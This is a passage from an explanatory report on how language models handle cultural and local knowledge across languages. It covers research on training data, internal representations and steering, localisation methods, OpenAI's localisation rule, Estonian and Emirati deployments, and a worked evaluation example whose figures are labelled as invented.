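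Adding languages to a dataset widened the range of places it covered, but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content. That share depended more on how people had collected the data. In the Aya Dataset, which a large multilingual community wrote, 68 percent of the prompts had cultural content.

Coverage of places within a language is also uneven. Among the Portuguese cultural samples in CulturaX that concern a place, 74 percent concern Brazil and 11 percent concern Portugal. In Spanish, the top three countries are Spain (32 percent), Mexico (13 percent) and Argentina (13 percent), the same three that Mor-Lan and colleagues found models over-represent when they answer in Spanish. A model that learned P(country | language) from such text would favour these countries.

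If the training data are public, a tester can check for missing text by searching for the facts that the model gets wrong. If those facts appear often, the errors need another explanation. If the data are not public, outsiders can only compare finished models, which gives weaker evidence. For example, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 on the Chinese questions in MSQA is consistent with a difference in training data, but no outsider has examined those data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. After controlling for command of the language, they found that using Chinese instead of English on questions about China added 1.44 units of ability for models from Chinese developers and 0.74 for other models. The figures for Arabic were 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for others, but only two models were Emirati.

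A developer can also change the data and retrain. Sahu and colleagues tried this with small models and an instruction set made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages. Further training on only the culturally labelled samples raised accuracy by 0.2 points on NormAd's etiquette stories, but lowered it by 0.8 points on BLEnD's everyday facts and by 5 points on a mathematics test. In a second experiment, they kept all the data and attached the labels for culture, place and subject to the samples. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 73.4 percent on NormAd but fell from 30 to 29 percent on BLEnD.

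The labels added no facts about any country, so the gain on NormAd suggests that the labels helped the model use what it already knew. That seems to conflict with the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". But all the prompts came from English, so neither experiment tested whether more local text would help. The model also made no progress on BLEnD, as one would expect if it lacked the facts.

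### Internal states that resemble English

A model might have read plenty about Indonesia and still give American answers because of how it stores what it knows. To see how researchers study this, it helps to know how a model produces a word. It represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates this list in dozens of steps, called layers:

state after layer j = state after layer j − 1 + update from layer j

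After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a fixed table of numbers, U, to get a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(next fragment) = softmax(U × final state)

Because the state has the same length after every layer, researchers can apply this last step after an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

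Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation, 花, blank. They used only Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly at each layer.

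In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only near the final layer. The same happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, and in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model thinks in English and then translates.

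Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences and four newer models. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2 and 41 percent in Aya 23, the model with the most training languages. The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. As Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water" and "lake", but no English versions of the grammatical words between them.

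They also intervened in the models. A steering vector is the difference between the hidden states for two kinds of text, for example

v = state for "love" − state for "hate"

Adding v to the model's state while it writes pushes the text towards love. Vectors made from English sentences generally steered the models' writing in other languages better than vectors made from sentences in those languages. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone, because it shows the English-like directions influence what the model writes.

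More recent work gives reason to distrust the lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same hidden states in three ways, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The logit lens found the most English.
- A "tuned lens", which learns to convert a middle state into the final one before decoding it, mostly found the language of the task. This is hardly surprising, since its training rewards it for predicting the final output.
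- A third method compared each state with clusters of states typical of each language, without decoding any words. It found less English than the logit lens.

The logit lens can only turn a state into words, so even a state that belonged to no language would come out as the nearest word, often an English one. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so their results don't show which method is right. They did find weaker signs of English in more multilingual models, such as the Swiss model Apertus. All their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

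Sharing between languages doesn't seem to depend on English either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a study in which a common space formed in the middle layers even when English didn't dominate the training data. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), researchers cut off models' written reasoning on mathematics problems in 11 languages to see when the models already had the answer. The answers emerged in much the same way in every language as in English. But a mathematics problem has the same answer everywhere, so this result reveals little about culture.

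An English-like internal state also doesn't make a model's answer American. The word "flower" may help a model reach 花 without affecting which flowers it recommends for a funeral in Taipei. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) traced three models' answers to BLEnD questions layer by layer. In the later layers, the models increasingly favoured answers from the country stereotypically linked to the prompt's language, such as Mexico for Spanish. A model can therefore share concepts across languages and still adjust its answer to the prompt's language in the later layers, although it may pick the wrong country.

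### When sharing knowledge erases local answers

To find out whether sharing harms local answers, researchers can increase it and see what happens. Han and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in six languages. They used four methods of cross-lingual alignment, which here means making a model treat its languages more alike and has nothing to do with values. For each method they measured two changes:

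transfer = Global MMLU accuracy after − Global MMLU accuracy before

localisation = BLEnD accuracy after − BLEnD accuracy before

They removed the countries' names from the BLEnD questions, so the language was the only clue to the right answer.

Every method improved transfer on average and made localisation worse. Training the model to give parallel sentences similar middle-layer states raised transfer most, by 2.3 points. Training it to prefer answers in the language of the question, a method that carries over English abilities, raised transfer by 1.9 points but lowered the BLEnD score by 3.4. Ordinary training on translated instructions raised transfer by 0.9 points and harmed localisation least. When a question offered an American or British answer, the trained models chose it more often as training went on.

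Global MMLU is an imperfect measure of universal knowledge, because over a quarter of the MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues checked required local knowledge, mostly of the West. Some of the gain in "transfer" could therefore be better knowledge of the United States, which would make the trade-off worse than it looks.

Han and colleagues then asked whether the lost answers were gone or only suppressed. They made a steering vector from the difference between BLEnD questions with and without the country's name, and added it to the model trained on translated instructions. Accuracy on BLEnD rose from 46.9 to 48.1 percent, so some of the knowledge was still there. The vector worked best at layer 28 of 48, while steering towards English helped transfer most at layer 20. Using each at its best layer improved both transfer and BLEnD accuracy.

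The two most strongly aligned models responded less to steering, which the researchers take as a sign that some cultural knowledge was permanently lost. But a single vector is a crude tool, and its failure to recover an answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A simpler check is to put the country's name back into the questions. If the model then does as well as it did before the training, it has only stopped using the language as a cue.

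Developers can run the same two tests whenever they change a model's multilingual training. If scores rise on universal questions but fall on local questions that don't name a country, the change has probably strengthened the model's tendency to give a common answer.

### Whose judgments shape post-training

A popular explanation for Western defaults is that a narrow group of people rates the answers in post-training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested the effects of post-training by comparing models before and after each step. It covered four chat models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, along with their base models and any available intermediate versions.

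In one test, the models read transcripts of a game in which speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English give hints and guess a secret word. The base models guessed correctly about 5 to 8 percent of the time, with a difference of about 1 point between dialects. After post-training, the difference was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. In one version of Mistral, this step raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Later preference training had much less effect.

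The base models' low scores make these results harder to interpret, because a model that can hardly play the game in any dialect can't show a large gap between dialects. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play and so revealed a weakness in Indian and Nigerian English left over from pretraining.

The results on opinions don't have this problem. On 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, post-training increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but changed it little relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia.

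But human raters can't be the direct cause in most of these models, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four. The reward model that scored answers during the training of one chat model, Starling, rated 99.4 percent of other countries more negatively than the United States, yet Starling itself didn't seem to pick up this bias.

Later work also points to the sample answers more than to the ratings. *Value Drifts* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on chat conversations, then trained it on two popular preference datasets using three methods. The stance of its answers on topics such as abortion barely changed during the preference training, though data that deliberately contrasted different values might have had more effect. In the OLMo models, too, the favourite country changed most during supervised fine-tuning.

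The languages of the sample answers used for fine-tuning also matter. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13 percent of the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, another of the chat models, was not in English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. Tülu improved at answering questions in most of the languages tested. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data were 99.9 percent English, got worse in six of nine languages on one of the two tests. As in the culture funnel, though, data in more languages does not necessarily include more local content.

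Fine-tuning may change which answer a model chooses without making its hidden states more English. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to increase the signs of English in those states, but found little systematic change. A tester who looked only at hidden states could therefore miss a change in the model's default answers.

To check whether post-training caused a gap, the tester needs the base model and each later version, and should give them all the same prompts in the same format. To show that the raters caused it, a developer would have to keep the prompts and candidate answers fixed, train one model on the choices of raters in Jakarta and another on those of raters in Chicago, and compare the two. Ryan and colleagues compared models that differed in several ways at once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the raters from that of the rest of the data.

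### Is the knowledge absent or unused?

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is missing knowledge. Sahu and colleagues criticise attempts to fix cultural gaps through prompts for assuming that the model already knows enough. Veselovsky and colleagues object to concluding from a model's poor answers in other languages that it lacks the knowledge.

Their test measures how much answers improve when the user names a country. Each question has a local and an American answer. For instance, the model has to say whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey. They ask the question in the local language without a country, and in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The explicit–implicit localisation gap is

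gap = P(local answer | English question, country named) − P(local answer | local-language question, no country)

For Turkey, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 91.3 percent of the time with the country named and 56.0 percent without it, so the gap is 35.3 points. The gap is more informative as a share of the errors:

all errors = errors left when the country is named + errors that disappear

44.0 = 8.7 + 35.3

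Naming Turkey removed 80 percent of the errors. The model apparently had the knowledge to avoid those errors but didn't use it. The remaining errors, which account for 8.7 points, may come from missing knowledge. If naming the country had raised the score only from 56 to 60 percent, most of the errors would have remained, which would suggest that the knowledge was absent. A small gain can also mean that the model was already right before the country was named, so testers should report both scores.

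The result depends heavily on the type of question. The table shows the same model's averages over the countries tested.

| Questions | No country | Country named | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city the user lives in | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Which name the user has | 60.7% | 90.9% | 77% |
| Food, traditions and laws, written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7% | 78.6% | 52% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 86.0% | 44% |

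Questions about cities and names make up 60 percent of the test. Someone who reads "I live in Turkey" needs little cultural knowledge to choose Istanbul over Chicago, and without that sentence they may have no good reason to choose either. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions when no country was given, which seems sensible. On the questions that most resemble a test of culture, only about half of the errors disappeared.

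Guessing also hides missing knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a two-option question will be right half the time. If Gemma still got 14 percent of the CulturalBench questions wrong with the country named, it may have been guessing on about 28 percent.

Veselovsky and colleagues' best evidence for unused knowledge comes from steering. They made vectors from the difference in the model's activations between prompts that did and didn't name a country, averaged them over every culture except Turkey's, and added the average to the model's activations as it answered Turkish questions. Local answers rose from 56.0 to 67.8 percent. The vector contained no information about Turkey, so the knowledge must have come from the model. Steering also worked when there were five options from five countries, which suggests that it did more than turn the model away from the American answer.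 For Russia, it raised local answers from 28.6 to 56.5 percent, where guessing would give 20.

The gap was smaller in larger models, at 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 points for the 70B version. It also shrank sharply when the prompt included a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency. A user who mentions lira may therefore get an answer suited to Turkey without naming the country. But naming the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

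Zhang and colleagues also argue that weak answers in a local language often don't reflect missing cultural knowledge. But their measure compares access to the same knowledge through English and through the local language. It can favour the local language even if the model knows very little in either language, so it can't show how much the model knows.

### Separating the country from the language

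Veselovsky and colleagues' formula changes two things at once, the language and the mention of a country. A model with weak Bengali could have a large gap even if it always assumed the right country. A tester can avoid this by adding a third version of each question, in the local language with the country named. The pattern of answers then suggests a cause:

| Local language, no country | Local language, country named | English, country named | Most likely cause |
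|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong default |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Weak command of the local language |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong default, and knowledge that English doesn't elicit |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missing knowledge |

The tester should repeat each version and count the patterns over many questions. Open answers are preferable because they are harder to guess. On Branco and colleagues' open questions about Portugal, for example, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to assume a Portuguese context removed about two thirds of its errors. Those errors came from assuming the wrong context by default, and the rest probably came from missing knowledge.

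The same model can fall into different rows for different subjects. Errors on common facts about large countries come mostly from the model's defaults, while obscure facts, like many of those in MSQA, are more often missing. Taarof doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because telling the larger models that they were in Iran hardly helped, but prompting them in Persian did.

For conduct, the tester also needs a version that states the relevant custom in the prompt. On CCBENCH, GPT-5.2 often left out customs that the prompt listed. Where such a custom clearly belonged in the answer, more Indonesian or Afghan text in pretraining might not have helped.

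## Localising a model and checking the result

If a gap comes from a wrong default, a developer can often close much of it with one sentence in the prompt. If the model lacks the facts, the developer has to supply documents or train it further. Both take more work, and further training can damage abilities the model already had. The choice also depends on the goal, since moving every answer towards a national average won't help a model adapt to individuals.

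### Naming the country

The easiest method is cultural prompting, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer adds a sentence such as "The user lives in Turkey" to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This sentence alone removed most of Gemma 2 9B's errors on questions about Turkey, as the explicit–implicit gap showed.

When localisation fails, answers typically become more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts in several languages, and measured how similar the stories were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Naming the country in the prompt raised the average similarity by 0.031 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.337 to 0.368. In GPT-4o it rose by only 0.007, which could be chance. A model grader also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country.

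A developer could try to limit this by saying what the country should affect, for example "Use Turkish laws, prices and institutions, but don't assume the user's religion or customs." A tester should compare the model's answers under that instruction and the plain one before relying on it.

### Supplying local documents

In retrieval, software searches a collection of local documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The developer can update the collection without retraining the model, so retrieval suits facts that change, such as benefit rules and school holidays.

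The gain depends on the search as well as the model:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a is the model's accuracy with that passage, and b is its accuracy without it. If r, a and b have the invented values of 50, 90 and 40 percent, overall accuracy is 65 percent. A tester can measure the value of a directly by giving the model the right passage every time. If accuracy rises to 90 percent, the developer should improve the search before spending money on training.

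Retrieval typically fails by finding nothing useful or by finding the wrong kind of source. The first problem may be why a standard web search added less than 5 points on MSQA. As examples of the second, a search for funeral customs may return a page for tourists, and a collection of government documents will favour the official view. Retrieval also does little for conduct if the model ignores the retrieved text, just as GPT-5.2 often ignored the customs listed in CCBENCH's prompts.

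### Steering internal activations

The steering vectors that revealed unused knowledge can also help the model use it. The developer adds a country's vector to the hidden state while the model writes, and can scale the vector to change how strong the effect is. The user's prompt stays the same, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside customer can't steer a closed model this way.

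Veselovsky and colleagues compared steering with naming the country on Gemma 2 9B. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the gain from steering as a share of the gain from naming the country.

| Questions | No country | Steered | Country named | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% | 65% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% | 43% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% | 21% |
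| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 16% |

Steering worked best on cities and names, which require the least cultural knowledge. A vector made from English prompts did better on the last two rows but still achieved only about 30 percent of the gain, so the typical failure is incomplete localisation.

In return, steering kept the stories more varied than naming the country did. Across five languages, the average similarity between stories was 0.33 with no country named, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with the country named. A model grader also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those from prompts naming the country, but readers from those countries didn't check the ratings.

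### Fine-tuning on local data

A developer can also fine-tune the model on prompts with locally suitable answers, which can demonstrate manners and judgment as well as facts. Most of the cost comes from finding people who can write or check those answers.

In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) built a dataset of 1,500 English prompts and answers on 30 areas of culture, based on a UNESCO classification. They found that culturally fine-tuned models scored 4 to 6 percent higher on a joint measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had 18 percent fewer cultural failures. The dataset averages only 50 samples per area, and because it is in English, the result doesn't show that a model would behave better in Thai or Urdu.

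When fine-tuning fails, the model typically loses something that the new data don't cover, as when Sahu and colleagues' models got worse at mathematics. Training can also teach a model to sound local without adding knowledge. If all the sample answers about weddings describe one region's customs, the model may learn to attribute those customs to everyone in the country.

### Building a regional or national model

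The most expensive method is to build a model for a region or country. Few countries can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so many projects start with an open model and continue its pretraining on local text. AI Singapore, a national programme, has done this with models such as Llama and Gemma for SEA-LION, which serves Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other Southeast Asian languages.

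Singapore's bias challenge included SEA-LION, but the number of flagged answers can't show whether regional training made the model less biased than the others. A fair test would compare SEA-LION with the open model it started from, on the same prompts.

Branco and colleagues made that kind of comparison for Portugal. Gervásio's 14-point lead over Llama disappeared once the prompt specified a Portuguese context, and the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash then beat both by at least 14 points. Regional projects typically fail this way, with developers spending heavily on a better default while general models stay ahead in knowledge. A government may still want a regional model for other reasons, such as control over the data or independence from a foreign supplier.

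### OpenAI's rule on localisation

Many governments will instead ask a leading developer to adapt its model. In February 2026, OpenAI promised that in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected reply must say what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promised to mark any information it adds.

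The rule has limits. The Model Spec of October 2025 did not allow localisation to override its stronger principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI encouraged outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the principles for consumer products, but did not require them to. A ministry that buys ChatGPT for its schools seems to belong to the second group.

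OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, but the rule appears to have survived. It was one of the "red-line principles". Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and says those principles are unchanged. The more specific promise about language and tone comes from the February statement, so it also depends on OpenAI standing by that statement.

Objectivity is also a strong default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. A model that follows this rule would not take the Turkish government's side in a dispute just because the question is in Turkish. But a ministry that builds its own application counts as a developer, so it could apparently request the perspective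 it prefers, within the Spec's firmer limits on manipulation and harm.

The revision also adds a default of following relevant social norms. Local manners clearly fall under it. It is less clear whether local opinions about, say, a daughter's duties to her father do too, since they are norms but can also change the substance of the advice.

### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI's February statement describes a pilot in Estonian schools. The programme, AI Leap, gives students a ChatGPT-based application that OpenAI built with University of Tartu researchers. The application asks questions to help students reach an answer themselves. Apolitical reports that it replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and that the team continually tests it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists. The published examples of these criteria all concern tutoring, such as whether the application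 prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

Some localisation concerns safety. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Thian interviews Ivo Visak, head of the AI Leap foundation. Visak observes that students use AI tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal topics. A student in distress therefore needs the emergency number 112 and Estonian youth services rather than advice to call 911. The foundation also works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' Estonian and cultural accuracy.

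The available results are mostly about use. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students. By March 2026, about two months after the national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the application each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) said ChatGPT Edu reached over 20,000 students. That figure probably counts students who had access, though more may have started using the application by then.

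The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised controlled trial that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026. A good result would show that the application helps students learn, but not that it is accurate about Estonia, because it could improve a student's algebra and still answer a civics question as if the student lived in another country.

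An independent analysis by the university's Centre for Ethics identified 12 risks, including risks to the sustainability of the Estonian language and culture, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026). AI Leap notes that these harms will not necessarily occur. Eurydice reports that the programme is already expanding to vocational education in the 2026/27 school year. Future evaluations should report results separately for students from Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority, because an application that replies in Estonian may work differently for them.

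### The reported Emirati version

A version for the United Arab Emirates would be a harder test of OpenAI's rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 to adapt ChatGPT through post-training. The adapted model would be fluent in the local dialect and follow content restrictions based on Emirati law and values. One person involved said a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's."

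OpenAI reportedly planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law restricts content and telling users when it did so. If the account of the political goal is accurate, though, the special version would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to change the balance of facts. eWeek gives no test results, so it's unclear how far the plan went or how such a model would answer.

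### Governments, citizens and factual balance

A government has good reasons to want influence over a localised model, because it is responsible for the law and the schools and knows which services exist. Without that influence, the model will follow a foreign company's defaults. Visak makes a similar argument for Estonia, whose language has only about a million speakers, so it can't count on the market to serve them well.

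But a government's wishes can differ from its citizens' values, and the survey by Yao and colleagues showed that citizens also differ among themselves. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals, so a model that expressed official Emirati values would poorly match the values of many of its users. Even in a democracy, a model that gives everyone the advice the majority favours serves the minority badly.

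The argument for protecting factual balance is that users can't easily correct bias they don't notice. Someone who finds a reply too blunt can ask for a gentler one, but a student reading a fluent account of a border dispute can't tell that half the relevant events are missing. A notice about legal restrictions helps when the developer has removed a passage, but much less when post-training has slanted the wording of every answer.

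A government could reply that "balance" is a judgment, and that an American company has no special authority to make it. That is a fair objection to rules about emphasis, such as how much space each side of a dispute should get. The objection is weaker when applied to facts about events, since whether an election was postponed doesn't depend on the reader's culture. Governments could reasonably decide the matters they set, such as emergency numbers and the curriculum, while users say what they value. Governments would then have little claim to change a model's account of what happened.

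### A before-and-after check

Suppose a ministry has fine-tuned a general assistant for a country where one person in five belongs to a minority. The tester compares the original model, the original with the country named in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model. The second version shows how much of the improvement could have been achieved just by naming the country in the prompt.

People who had no part in the training write the test questions, so the fine-tuned model can't have learned the answers. All three versions get the same questions, and the graders don't know which version produced each reply. The tester sets the required scores in advance, so the ministry can't excuse a bad result afterwards. All the figures below are invented.

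| Measure | Original | Country named | Fine-tuned | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge, all 1,000 questions | 53.0% | 64.4% | 69.2% | At least 63% |
| Local knowledge, 200 questions about the minority | 45% | 46% | 34% | At least 43% |
| Conduct: respects a custom the user follows | 41% | 58% | 72% | At least 51% |
| Stereotyping: imposes a custom the user rejects | 8% | 11% | 26% | At most 12% |
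| Factual balance: key facts included | 85% | 84% | 71% | At least 82% |
| General ability | 81% | 81% | 80% | At least 79% |

The ministry could truthfully announce that fine-tuning improved local knowledge by 16.2 points. However, naming the country achieved 11.4 of those points, and the total hides a loss. On the 800 questions about the majority, the fine-tuned model rose from 55 to 78 percent. On the 200 about the minority, it gained 14 correct answers and lost 36:

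change = (14 − 36) / 200 = −11 points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(14 + 36 − 22² / 200) / 200 = 6.8 points

The fall is larger than the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation uses only the questions on which the two versions differ, so it is more precise than comparing two separate samples. The tester should also ask questions in the minority's language and have members of the minority judge the conduct.

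The conduct and stereotyping scores have to be read together. The fine-tuned model respects customs more often when users follow them, but it also imposes them more often on users who have rejected them, so it has apparently learned to apply the customs to everyone.

To measure factual balance, the tester chose 40 contested topics and had experts from opposing sides agree on ten key facts for each. Half of the 400 facts are awkward for the government.

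| Facts included | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward for the government (200) | 168 | 112 |
| Other facts (200) | 172 | 172 |

The fine-tuned model lost only the awkward facts, whereas it would probably have lost both kinds if its answers had only become shorter. Its replies mentioned a legal restriction for only 6 of the 56 missing facts. The sample answers used in training probably left awkward facts out, so the developer should check those answers first.

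The original model with the country named meets every requirement, while the fine-tuned model fails three. The ministry should release the first version, which is also cheaper, and return to fine-tuning once it has added material from the minority and corrected the answers on contested topics.
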